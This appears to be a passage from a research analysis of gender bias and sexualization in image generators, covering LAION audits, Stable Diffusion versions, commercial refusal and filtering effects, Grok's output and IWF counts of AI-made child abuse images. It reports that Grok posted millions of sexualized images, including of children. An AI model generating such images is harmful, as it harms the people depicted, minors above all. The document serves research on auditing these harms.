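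Wu and colleagues examined text encodings for a different bias. They measured whether Stable Diffusion treats prompts with "person" more like prompts with "man" or prompts with "woman" at each stage of image generation. In version 1.4, the encodings of "person" prompts had an average similarity of 0.931 to those of "man" prompts and 0.909 to those of "woman" prompts, a gap of 0.022. The gap after denoising was 0.028. They conclude that the bias originates in the text encoding.

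Their figures for version 2.0, which has a different encoder, make this less certain. The gap between encodings was only 0.002, but the gap after denoising was still 0.023. Similarity scores from different encoders aren't on the same scale, so the drop from 0.022 to 0.002 may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the encoder's gap poorly predicted the size of the gap after denoising, which suggests that the rest of the generator contributes too.

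### Audits of LAION

Birhane and colleagues first examined LAION-400M through its public search page. Nonsexual searches, including ordinary words for female relatives, returned many pornographic images. This established that the dataset contained such images, but not how common they were for each word, because the search page ranked results with CLIP, and a biased ranking could have put rare images at the top.

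The researchers therefore also searched the captions directly. For three nonsexual words, 16% to 34% of the matching entries had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. These shares may be too high because the list included "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses, and the researchers do not say whether they matched only whole words. If they didn't, "hot" would have matched every caption or address containing "photo".

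LAION's own NSFW labels, which also came from CLIP, flagged only about 5% of the 25,201 entries that the word list had caught. Either the word list caught too many entries or the labels missed too many, and probably both. The audit is therefore good evidence that plain words came with sexual content in LAION-400M, but weak evidence of how often.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, reports that nearly 30% of the two billion image-caption pairs in LAION's English collection are duplicates. An image that appears many times influences training more than a single copy does, so a share based on distinct images could also misstate what the generator learned.

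*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete audit. It used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the collection, and found that about 42% were men and 35% women. The asymmetry depends on how the images present women and girls, so women being less common doesn't explain it. The audit did not label age or sexualization, so the shares of sexualized images among those captioned "girl" and those captioned "boy" are still missing.

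### Does training data predict bias?

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether their counts predict how models behave. For each of more than 2,600 words for occupations, roles and traits, they calculated the share of women among images whose captions contained the word, leaving out images that showed both genders. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women, and how often Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 drew a woman for it.

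A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in one CLIP model, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. This strongly supports the idea that generators reproduce the pairings in their data, but it doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of the bias. A web collection reflects widely shared stereotypes, so it would also predict the biases of a model trained on a different web collection. This is partly the case here, since Stable Diffusion's text encoder wasn't trained on LAION. The result therefore can't show whether the encoder or the images used to train the generator mattered more.

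The study also measured which gender appears in images for a word such as "sailor", whereas the audits of girls and boys specify the gender in the prompt and measure how the person is presented. The two biases could arise in the same way, but predicting one well is only indirect evidence about the other.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 embedding association tests on each of 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. In a regression, the training dataset predicted a model's effect sizes, while the model's design, its size and the amount of data had no significant effect. Effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's data than for models trained on a collection whose makers had replaced people's names with "person". The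 largest difference from that collection, 0.61, was for data that a neural network had filtered to improve performance.

These tests measured how strongly models associate groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. For gender, the expected bias was that women seem more pleasant than men, which is very different from sexualization. The datasets also differ in many ways, so the regression can't identify which differences matter.

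The results of Wolfe and colleagues both support and complicate this finding. One of their nine models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, has the same design as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but was trained on LAION-400M. It was the only model with a significant effect on all nine tests, six of emotion and three of profession. Its effect was larger than that of OpenAI's version on eight of them, as one would expect if training data matters. But the other eight models, all trained on OpenAI's data, also differed greatly from one another, with effect sizes for strong anger ranging from 0.26 to 1.26. Training data can't explain this variation, some of which may be noise from using photographs of only ten women.

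### An experiment that could establish cause

To show that captions cause the asymmetry, researchers would have to train the same generator twice and change only the captions. In the second run, they could replace gendered words with "person" only in the captions of sexualized images, so that the gendered words no longer come with such images. This would be better than swapping "woman" and "man" at random, which would make the words lose their meaning. As a control, they could train a third generator with the same number of replacements in the captions of harmless images, in case having fewer gendered words makes a difference by itself.

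Changing the captions separately for CLIP and for the rest of the generator would distinguish the two sources:

- If the asymmetry shrinks only when CLIP trained on the edited captions, the encoder is responsible.
- If it shrinks only when the rest of the generator did, the generator's own training is responsible.
- If each change removes part of it, both contribute.

The researchers would need several training runs for each version, since training involves chance. They could test the mechanism without prompts about minors by using prompts that name adult women and men.

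None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment, though another study may have. Kuchlous and colleagues came closest. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with women making up half of each category. They paired these balanced images with biased word encodings from an older language model, which places "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man".

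Two reviewers sorted the usable pictures by gender. Women made up 59.6% of 109 nurses, 44.6% of 130 philosophers and 50.4% of 139 people in general. The gap between nurses and philosophers is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28, so it is probably not due to chance in which pictures the model generated. The researchers conclude that biased encodings alone can produce biased pictures. However, they report only one trained model, and another training run might have produced a different skew. Training a second model with the encodings of "woman" and "man" exchanged would be a good check. The skew was also modest, which would be consistent with balanced images limiting the effect of a biased encoder.

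OpenAI instead changed the training images. Its post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, trained with identical settings on data with and without violent and sexual images. The version trained without those images generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it. This is direct evidence that training images affect sexual output, but the post does not report a comparison of outputs for plain prompts naming girls and boys.

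The filtering also reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, and the filtered model generated almost only men for "a ceo". OpenAI suggests two reasons: the data may have shown women in more sexualized contexts, and the classifiers that removed the images may have been biased. The first would support the usual explanation of the asymmetry, but the caption counts are not enough to distinguish it from classifier bias, which also affects NSFW flags in audits.

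*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) uses rules to swap gendered words in captions, such as "policeman", for their counterparts, and leaves captions without a gender unchanged. The new captions match pictures edited to change the person's apparent gender. Because the captions and images change together, training a model on them can't isolate the effect of the captions.

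## Open Stable Diffusion versions and commercial generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the more widely used of the two generators in the 2023 audit, dates from August 2022. Several successors have replaced it, and many people now make pictures through services run by OpenAI, Google or Meta. The audit's rates apply to these systems only if they respond to plain prompts about girls and boys much as the audited generators did. Newer Stable Diffusion versions produce less sexual content when a prompt asks for it, but it is much less clear whether the gap between girls and boys has also narrowed. An audit of a commercial service also measures a different quantity.

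### What changed in Stable Diffusion

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared Stable Diffusion versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested matched captions.) The table combines the paper's history of the releases with what Doh and colleagues report about version 3.5 and general background on the text encoders.

| Version | Released | Training images | Text encoder |
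|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.5 | August and October 2022 | Parts of LAION-5B, no NSFW filter | OpenAI's CLIP |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | LAION-5B after an NSFW filter | A CLIP model trained on LAION data |
| XL | July 2023 | Undisclosed | Two CLIP models |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | Undisclosed, with some NSFW filtering | Two CLIP models and a language model |

For version 2, the developer, Stability AI, made the change aimed most directly at sexual content by removing adult images from the training data. Such a filter can remove all the pornography and still leave most of an asymmetry in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 training images captioned "woman" are sexualized, 5 of them explicit and 15 suggestive, and that 4 of every 100 captioned "man" are, 1 explicit and 3 suggestive. Removing only the explicit images lowers the sexualized share from 20% to about 16% (15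 of 95) for women and from 4% to about 3% (3 of 99) for men, so the ratio stays at about five. The 2023 audit also counted suggestive pictures, so a generator trained on the filtered images could do almost as badly on it as one trained on the full set.

The filter may also have removed harmless pictures, especially of women. The CLIP-based classifier that LAION supplied for this purpose wrongly flagged far more photographs of women than of men in tests by Leu and colleagues. Such errors would leave the generator fewer ordinary pictures of women to learn from. The effect on its output would depend on how many suggestive pictures the filter also removed.

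Version 2 changed both the text encoder and the training images, so comparing it with version 1 can't show which change affected the pictures. XL also has a denoising network three times as large, with 2.6 billion parameters instead of about 860 million.

Doh and colleagues report that, according to the public documentation, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 used NSFW classifiers, removed near-duplicates, ranked images by aesthetic quality and added captions written by a vision-language model. The new captions could weaken the association between "girl" and sexual content if they replaced alt text full of sexual search terms. Aesthetic ranking could strengthen it if the ranking program gives higher scores to sexualized pictures of women, as at least one reward model that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested seemed to do.

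The output filter that blacked out pictures in the 2023 audit had no part in training any version of Stable Diffusion, so researchers can run it on pictures from each version and compare the results.

### Prompts that ask for harmful content

Wu, Shen and colleagues used the output filter in this way. They collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce unsafe pictures and made ten pictures per prompt with each version, 40,020 in total. On average, the filter flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from XL.

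The rate fell by almost half over nine months of releases. The prompts also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, but most were sexual. Two of the researchers looked at the pictures and saw improvement only in the sexually explicit category. They attribute this improvement to the filtering of training images. Stability AI has confirmed such filtering for version 2, but for XL it is the researchers' guess.

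Part of the drop comes from how the team chose its prompts. For 400 of them, it accepted only prompts that came with a picture already flagged as NSFW. Half of these were from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures that people had made with early versions of Stable Diffusion. Prompts chosen because an early version produced an NSFW picture will tend to produce fewer such pictures on any other version, even if that version is no safer. But the rate also fell on the three other collections of prompts, for which the paper mentions no such condition, so the choice of prompts can't explain the whole improvement.

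The comparison also assumes that the NSFW filter catches the same share of sexual pictures from every version. Another experiment in the same study gives some reason to doubt this. A program trained to recognize AI-generated pictures using images from version 1.5 correctly identified 98.4% of that version's pictures, but only 36.7% of XL's. The NSFW filter is unlikely to fail as badly, because it does a different job and was not trained on one version's pictures.

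XL seems to have become safer partly by ignoring words in the prompt. For 19 of 21 prompts with explicitly sexual terms, its pictures were safe but only partly matched the prompt. This doesn't help with a plain prompt that names a girl, which contains no sexual term to ignore. XL's results on 29 prompts with only an implicit sexual association are more relevant. Its pictures for all 29 were safe and plausibly matched the prompt, while version 2.1 still produced sexual pictures for some prompts of this kind, despite its filtered training images. If the usual explanation of the asymmetry is right, the word "girl" also leads to sexual pictures through an implicit association, so this is modest evidence that XL would do better on the 2023 audit's prompts.

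Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded on each of two sharing sites in June 2024. Five were official releases, from version 1.4 to version 3, and five were models that users had modified. The 50 prompts asked for nudity, sexual acts, violence or compromising pictures of public figures. They ran each prompt 20 times per model and repeated the prompts about public figures for several people, producing 24,000 pictures. A commercial moderation service labeled the results.

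On average, only 35.5% of a model's pictures were safe, meaning that they triggered none of the service's categories. Version 3, the newest, had the highest share, at 55.1%. None of the models ever refused, because a downloaded model has no way to decline. A "safe" result therefore only means that the classifier didn't find the requested content in the picture.

The study also compares prompts for nude men with prompts for nude women, and reports that the pictures had the requested content at average rates of 30.6% for men and 69.4% for women. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of the flagged pictures rather than separate rates. Because there were ten prompts for each gender, flagged pictures were about 2.3 times as common for women under either reading.

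This resembles the asymmetry between girls and boys, except that both sets of prompts here requested sexual content, so a flag means the model did what the user asked. Schneider and Hagendorff suggest that the training images contained more female than male nudity, and the models may have had less material from which to learn male nudity. Their result supports the usual explanation for the asymmetry, but it can't show how often a prompt that doesn't request sexual content returns a sexualized picture.

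These studies can't reliably update the 2023 figures, because nobody has tested whether unrequested sexual content declines at the same pace as requested sexual content. If it does, XL's rate for girls would be about 23%. This estimate multiplies Stable Diffusion's 42% for girls by 0.54, because XL's rate was 54% of version 1.5's in the comparison by Wu, Shen and colleagues.

Rates from different sets of harmful prompts aren't comparable either. Schneider and Hagendorff measured an unsafe rate of 44.9% for version 3, four times the 11.3% that the other study found for XL. But version 3 was the safest of the ten models Schneider and Hagendorff tested, which included XL. The two studies' rates differ because they used different prompts and classifiers.

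### Plain prompts on newer versions

Wu, Shen and colleagues also ran prompts that named an occupation or a trait but no gender. They made 50 pictures per prompt with each version and recorded which gender appeared, but not whether the pictures were sexualized. Averaged over ten occupations, the more common gender made up 92% of the pictures from version 1.5, 96% from version 2.1 and 99% from XL. Men made up 55% of the cooks in version 1.5 and all of them in XL.

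Over the same three releases, the models produced less sexual content when asked for it, but their pictures of occupations became more one-sided. Progress on one problem is poor evidence of progress on another, so an audit of how models depict girls and boys would have to count sexualized pictures directly.

A few studies have compared how Stable Diffusion sexualizes adult women and men. Ghosh and Caliskan found a gap on version 2.1 despite its filtered training images, as did Doh and colleagues, who also found one on version 3.5 Medium. The human raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* saw no such gap under neutral prompts, but that comparison pools version 3.5 Large with F-Lite, which could have masked a gap in Stable Diffusion if F-Lite treats women and men alike.

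The table sorts the results by the kind of prompt. A dash means that none of these studies gives a result for the combination.

| Version | Plain prompts: girls and boys | Plain prompts: women and men | Prompts for harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 or 1.5 | Up to 42% and at most 9% flagged | – | 20.9% flagged |
| 2.1 | – | Higher for women | 14.4% flagged |
| XL | – | – | 11.3% flagged |
| 3 or 3.5 | – | Higher for women by classifier, no clear gap by human raters | 44.9% flagged (other prompts and classifier) |

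Doh and colleagues found a possibly related change when they compared the faces each version generates for prompts without an adjective with those it generates for "attractive" and "unattractive". On version 2.1, only the default faces of Asian women were measurably closer to the attractive faces than to the unattractive ones. On version 3.5, the same CLIP-based measure showed this for women in all three racial groups but for no group of men. A measure based on face recognition also showed a shift for white and Black men, though a much smaller one than for women. The researchers measured attractiveness, not sexualization, and cropped the pictures to the face. Still, the newer version seems to idealize women more by default, which makes it harder to assume that it would sexualize them less.

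The fourth premise therefore holds only partly for open models. A gap between women and men has probably survived the filtering of training data, so the gap between girls and boys is unlikely to have vanished. But there is no good basis for estimating its current size.

### Why a hosted service yields a different quantity

An open model returns one picture for every prompt, while a hosted service can change the prompt, reject it, or withhold the finished picture. Each of these affects what an auditor measures.

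*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade, OpenAI's DALL-E and Meta's Emu. The two Stable Diffusion models drew men more often than women, and Emu was more balanced. DALL-E drew women more often in most tests, which may be because OpenAI altered the prompts before the model received them, as the researchers noticed. They also noticed that Emu used information about the user when they generated images through WhatsApp.

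Either practice undermines a matched-prompt test. If a language model expands two prompts that differ only in "woman" and "man" into paragraphs, the paragraphs can also differ in clothing, pose and setting. If the service draws on the user's profile, two auditors can get different results from the same prompt. The comparison still measures how the service treats the two requests, but it doesn't isolate how the image model responds to the changed word.

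#### Rates per picture and per request

If a service refuses 80 of 100 requests that name a girl, and a classifier flags 4 of the 20 pictures the service returns, the flag rate is 20% per picture but 4% per request.

The rate of violations per request can be much lower than the rate per picture shown. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with rule-breaking prompts, 0.52% of requests led to a violating picture. But the service would have shown pictures for only 10.9% of requests, so nearly 5% of the pictures shown would have broken the rules. A parent needs the rate per request to know how often a request goes wrong, while research on the pictures in circulation needs the rate per picture.

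When a service refuses prompts naming girls and prompts naming boys at different rates, the choice can determine whether the results show an asymmetry. This table shows three invented services, each given 100 requests per prompt.

| Service | Prompt | Refused or withheld | Pictures shown | Flagged | Per picture | Per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses most requests for girls | girl | 80 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 4% |
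| | boy | 0 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| Refuses half the requests for girls | girl | 50 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| | boy | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Checks finished pictures | girl | 36 | 64 | 4 | 6% | 4% |
| | boy | 4 | 96 | 6 | 6% | 6% |

With the service that refuses most requests for girls, a picture of a girl is five times as likely to be sexualized as a picture of a boy, but this difference does not appear in the rate per request. The image model of the service that refuses half the requests sexualizes girls and boys equally often. The apparent bias against boys in that service's rate per request comes entirely from the refusals.

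The service that checks finished pictures gives the most misleading results. Suppose its model drew 100 pictures of girls and 100 of boys, and 40 of the girls' pictures and 10 of the boys' were sexualized. If the output filter withheld 36 of the sexualized pictures of girls and 4 of those of boys, the remaining pictures would have the same flag rate for both groups, and an outside auditor would not see the model's 30-point gap. A filter can also create a gap. If the model drew 10 sexualized pictures of each group and the filter withheld 2 of girls and 8 of boys, the flag rates among the remaining pictures would be about 8% for girls and 2% for boys.

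A service can refuse a prompt before the model generates a picture, or it can filter the picture afterward. Refusals before generation don't depend on the picture, so if the auditor repeats a single prompt, they shrink the sample without biasing the rate of sexualized pictures. An output filter removes sexualized pictures in particular, which lowers the measured rate. Users often can't tell which happened, and the refusal message may be the same for both.

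#### What refusals leave unknown about the model

An auditor can still set limits on how the model behind a service behaves. Let f be the share of requests that led to a flagged picture and r the share that the service refused or withheld. The withheld pictures could all have been sexualized, or none of them, so:

f ≤ the model's own flag rate ≤ f + r

For the 100 requests with 80 refusals, the model's rate for girls is between 4% and 84%. The range is as wide as the refusal rate, and sending more requests doesn't narrow it. Once a service refused about a quarter of the requests for girls and a quarter of those for boys, the two ranges would overlap even if the gap were as large as Stable Diffusion 1.4's, 42% against 9%, so this method couldn't establish it.

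Frequent refusals also make the rate per picture imprecise. With 4 flagged pictures out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%, so the auditor would need several hundred more requests for a useful estimate.

### What audits of commercial generators have measured

The researchers who studied sexualization most closely mostly had to leave out commercial generators. Wolfe and colleagues excluded DALL-E because they didn't know what precautions it had against bias, and GLIDE because OpenAI had filtered it so that it would not produce pictures of people. Both decisions make sense for a study of what CLIP has learned, since a low rate could have reflected OpenAI's precautions rather than the absence of a bias. As a result, the best-known audit comparing girls and boys has no figure for any commercial service.

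Castleman and Korolova wanted to include Google's Imagen in their study of Black and white girls, but it refused so many prompts for pictures of minors that they couldn't collect enough images. A service that refuses nearly every request gives users very few sexualized images per request, but the refusals leave the bias of the underlying model almost entirely unknown.

Of the four systems they tested, only Meta's refused any prompts. They still analyzed 360 pictures from each system, so their ratings of age and clothing cover everything the other three models produced, but only the pictures that passed Meta's checks. A difference between Meta and the open models could come from the image models, the refusals or both.

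They also tested whether Meta's refusals depended on race by sending prompts that were identical except for the girl's race, each at least 15 times. The system refused fewer requests for Black girls than for white or Asian girls, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The test was too small to rule out a substantial bias. The researchers sent 15 requests per group and compared refusals using Fisher's exact test. If the system refused 10 requests for one group, a lower count for the other would be significant at the 5% level only if it were 3 or less. They would have needed about 100 requests per group for a good chance of detecting a true difference between refusal rates of 50% and 70%. They kept the number low because Meta offered no official interface for automated requests and might have blocked them. They sent no requests for boys, so they couldn't compare refusal rates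 for girls and boys.

Some evidence suggests that commercial systems treat requests differently by gender. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri summarizes his earlier tests of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content, and generated violent pictures of men more readily than comparable pictures of women. The tests did not cover plain prompts about children, but if a similar difference exists for those prompts, the gap between rates per picture and rates per request would be larger for girls than for boys.

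#### The audit of Gemini and GPT Image

Audits of recent commercial generators usually measure the demographics of the people shown rather than sexualization, and Balestri's newer study is an example. In January 2026 he tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI has since followed with ChatGPT Images 2.5. He used four short prompts that asked for a photorealistic picture of a person without stating gender, age or occupation. Each service produced 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both services, and software estimated the gender, race, age and skin tone of the people shown.

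| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Men | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| Labeled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 years | 31.7 years |

The two services have opposite gender defaults, and OpenAI's also depends heavily on the wording. OpenAI's service drew men for 99% of the pictures of "a human being", but women for 73% of the pictures of "someone". Because near-synonyms can produce such different results, results from a single template, like the one in the 2023 audit, are weak evidence for claims about a commercial generator.

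These defaults would also affect a simple count of sexualized pictures. Suppose, with invented rates, that a classifier flagged 5% of the women and 1% of the men on both services. With each service's mix of genders, the overall flag rate would be 4.7% for Gemini and 2.2% for GPT Image. Gemini would look about twice as prone to sexualization, even though the two services had the same rate for each gender. To avoid this, an auditor has to name the gender in the prompt, or at least report the rates for women and men separately.

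Children rarely appeared in Balestri's pictures, so the pictures can't show how either service depicts girls or boys. For adults, running an NSFW classifier over the existing files would easily give a first estimate. A new audit with matched prompts for women and men would be better, and the scale of Balestri's study suggests that it is practical. With 400 pictures per prompt, the 4-point gap between rates of 5% and 1% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, small enough to distinguish the gap from zero.

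No independent audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report rates of sexualized pictures for girls and boys from matched prompts on a commercial generator. The companies are best placed to measure these rates because they can see which requests their services refuse and which pictures their filters withhold. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 already separates blocked requests, harmless pictures and violating pictures for rule-breaking prompts. The same breakdown for ordinary matched prompts, with a count of the pictures caught by the output filter, would give the rate per request, per picture and for the model before output filtering.

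## What models produce unasked and what users request

Matched prompts test how often a generator sexualizes someone when the user hasn't asked for it. Most news coverage instead reports how many sexual images people make with these systems. Several organizations published large counts of such images in 2026, but these counts don't update the 2023 audit because they measure something different.

The two quantities can move independently. Take two invented services that each produce 1,000 pictures and fulfill every request for a sexual one.

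| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a sexual picture | 500 | 10 |
| Plain requests | 500 | 990 |
| Share of plain requests that return a sexualized picture | 1% | 30% |
| Sexualized pictures nobody requested | 5 | 297 |
| All sexualized pictures | 505 | 307 |

Service A produces more sexualized pictures in total, but a user with a plain request is 30 times as likely to get one from Service B. A matched-prompt audit would find Service B's problem but mostly miss Service A's.

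### The estimate of three million Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, can post pictures on the social network X. The most cited count of its output is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The organization drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. Separately, people reviewed images that software had picked out and found 101 sexualized images of someone who was clearly under 18. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children.

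Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. The 95% interval for the smaller one is about 19,000 to 28,000. This interval does not account for images of children that the software missed or images whose subject was not clearly a minor, so the true number could well be higher.

Classification errors matter more for the 3 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports its tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualized) with recall (or sensitivity). The true count equals the flagged count times precision divided by recall. An F1 of 95% could mean perfect recall and about 90% precision, or the reverse, so the true count could be from 2.7 to 3.3 million if the score holds for this sample.

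The definition is broad. It covers any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear, so an ordinary beach photograph would count.

The New York Times (2026) made a separate estimate from 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified the images that contained women, another identified the sexual ones, and reporters checked a selection by hand. heise online's *Analyses* puts the newspaper's conservative figure at 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The two estimates don't conflict, since the newspaper's covers only women and the other covers everybody. But the difference between them isn't the number of men and children, because the definitions and classifiers also differ.

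The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyze the prompts, which is the most important limit on using its findings to determine what Grok produces unasked. In a hypothetical example, 65% of the output would be sexualized if 60% of users requested a sexual image and Grok also sexualized 12.5% of the other pictures, or if 30% requested one and Grok sexualized half of the rest. Users would have requested most of the sexualized images in the first case, while the second would show a serious problem with Grok's defaults.

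The researchers did not capture the original pictures either, so the total mixes edited photographs with pictures made from text alone. (For the same reason, the evidence does not support heise online's description of all the images as "deepfakes".) An edit starts from a particular person in particular clothes, so it is a poor test of what a model associates with a word.

The published table doesn't separate girls from boys or give the number of harmless images of children, so it can't be used to calculate a flag rate for images of children or any asymmetry in that rate.

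### Illegal images found by the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. It counts only AI-made images that meet the legal definition, not all sexualized ones. The IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that its analysts found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *En seis meses, usando la IA, ya se generaron más imágenes* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, a rise of 40%.

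Analysts recorded age and sex for 6,221 of the 6,310 images, and 6,094 of those (98%) showed girls. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports similar shares for earlier years, 97% in 2025 and 98% in 2024. It also gives a slightly higher total for 2025, 4,586, which would make the rise 38%.

These images are not a random sample of what people make. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its count of AI-made videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The same must be true of still images. The video count rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and the analysts have the impression that some people may have moved from stills to video. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) notes that the 2026 figures cover only stills.

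The mix of images also changed abruptly. According to *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), from the Dutch news site Metro, the least severe of the three legal categories made up 62% of the images in 2025 and 88% in the first half of 2026. Metro reports this under a heading about growing severity, but the figures show a shift toward less severe images. Analysts found 350 images in the most severe category in those six months, compared with roughly 1,050 in all of 2025. People may have made different images in 2026, or analysts may have come across different sites, but the totals alone can't show which.

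The images are also not independent. The IWF says some creators make large sets depicting the same child. If a typical set had 60 images, the 6,221 images would reflect only about 100 separate choices of whom to depict. The share of girls would still be very high, but a few prolific creators could shift it by several percentage points.

Finally, the ages in the IWF's images barely overlap with those in the 2023 audit, which tested prompts for ages 12 to 18. About 79% of the IWF's images showed children aged 7 to 13. The age bands that Perfil lists leave only 124 images, or 2%, for ages 14 to 17. Counting may explain some of this, since analysts can't easily establish that a generated person who might be 17 or 20 is a minor.

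### Requests to pages that generated nothing

The most direct evidence about what users request comes from AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Paul Bouchaud and Silvia Semenzin put their own image-editing pages on a large platform for sharing AI models. Every request returned an error message instead of an image. In one week the pages logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

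The percentages in the report have different bases, which is easy to miss. The counts in this table are calculated from them.

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualize the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, with a woman pictured | 95% of those | 622 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

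The researchers protected users' privacy by not logging accounts or devices, so nobody knows how many people sent the 53 requests involving minors. Deduplication removes identical submissions, but if someone got an error and rephrased a request, the new version would count as a second request. The report doesn't break down the minors by gender, and it is unclear how many of the people pictured were real.

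Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such pages because they didn't advertise theirs as sexual. That is reasonable for pages of this type, but the figure doesn't apply to image editing in general. Someone whose request a mainstream service would refuse has more reason to try an unknown page than someone who wants to remove a background, which almost any service can do.

Despite these limits, the study helps separate what users request from what models add. It found the 95% share of women in the requests themselves, and no images were generated, so models' tendencies could not have directly affected the result.

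### Why a high share of girls can't confirm a default tendency

Girls appeared in 98% of the illegal images in the IWF's figure. The 2023 audit measured how often prompts naming a girl produced sexualized images. Converting one figure to the other would require knowing how many harmless pictures of girls and boys people generate, which the IWF has no reason to count, and what people asked for each time.

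At least three things determine the ratio of girls to boys in a collection of requested images:

girls found / boys found = (requests for girls / requests for boys) × (success rate for girls / success rate for boys) × (chance of being found for girls / chance of being found for boys)

If the 127 other images in the IWF's data all showed boys, the ratio on the left is 6,094 / 127, or about 48. The 98% figure is consistent with users requesting girls 48 times as often as boys, with no difference in the other two factors. It is also consistent with users requesting girls 8 times as often, succeeding twice as often, and producing images that analysts were three times as likely to find.

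The second factor covers only pictures that users requested, so it also differs from the default tendency. Even if a generator added something the user hadn't requested, a person had to keep the image and usually share it before the IWF could find it, so human choices would still shape the collection.

When users' preferences are this lopsided, the share of girls among the resulting images is also a very insensitive measure of model bias. Schneider and Hagendorff found that, for adults, open models' pictures had the requested sexual content about 2.3 times as often for women as for men. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of requests concern girls and that generators produce the requested content 2.3 times as often for girls as for boys. The ratio of girls to boys would rise from 19 to about 44, but the share of girls would rise only from 95% to 98%. A change in where analysts search could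 easily hide the three-point effect of this substantial bias.

The third factor can have a large effect. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) covers blackmail with intimate images, which young people can report through a service called Report Remove. Boys account for 95% of those reports. This doesn't contradict the 98%, because it concerns a different offense reported through a different channel. Together, the two figures show that one organization's data can be almost entirely about girls or boys, depending on what it counts and who reports it.

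### Could a default tendency make misuse easier?

Unrequested and requested sexualization could still be connected. If the usual explanation of the asymmetry is right, the training images that lead a generator to sexualize girls unasked could also make it better at doing so on request. The asymmetry measured with plain prompts would then be a sign of an ability that people can misuse.

The IWF offers some support for the idea that generators' abilities affect what people make. It suggests that younger children may predominate in its data on AI-made images partly because some generators depict them more easily. This possible explanation concerns age rather than gender. The IWF also says that people request and create such images for all age groups.

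A default tendency to sexualize could also influence users, though this is speculative. Someone who gets sexualized pictures without requesting them may come to see them as normal or go on to ask for more. Neither the Grok estimate nor the IWF's figures could detect such an effect, because both start from finished images, and the AI Forensics pages did not show pictures to anyone.

User demand probably explains most of the imbalance in these counts, and a generator's tendencies may add to it. The requests in the AI Forensics study are fairly strong evidence for the claim about demand where women are concerned. For girls compared with boys, the claim is an inference, because the study didn't report the minors' gender.

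The best evidence of a link would be records that pair each prompt with its result. A company with such records could count the sexualized pictures of girls that its service produced and how many of them came from plain prompts. If the share were 1%, users would have requested almost all of these pictures. If it were 30%, the default tendency would be a major source of them. The company could publish both counts without releasing any prompts or images.

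Researchers could test whether the two tendencies go together by measuring the gap between women and men in each of several generators, under both plain prompts and requests for sexual content. They could use only prompts about adults, especially since new offenses restrict tests involving children. If the generators with the largest gap under plain prompts also had the largest gap under sexual requests, a shared cause would be more plausible. The comparison would need a dozen or more models, because results from two or three could match by chance.

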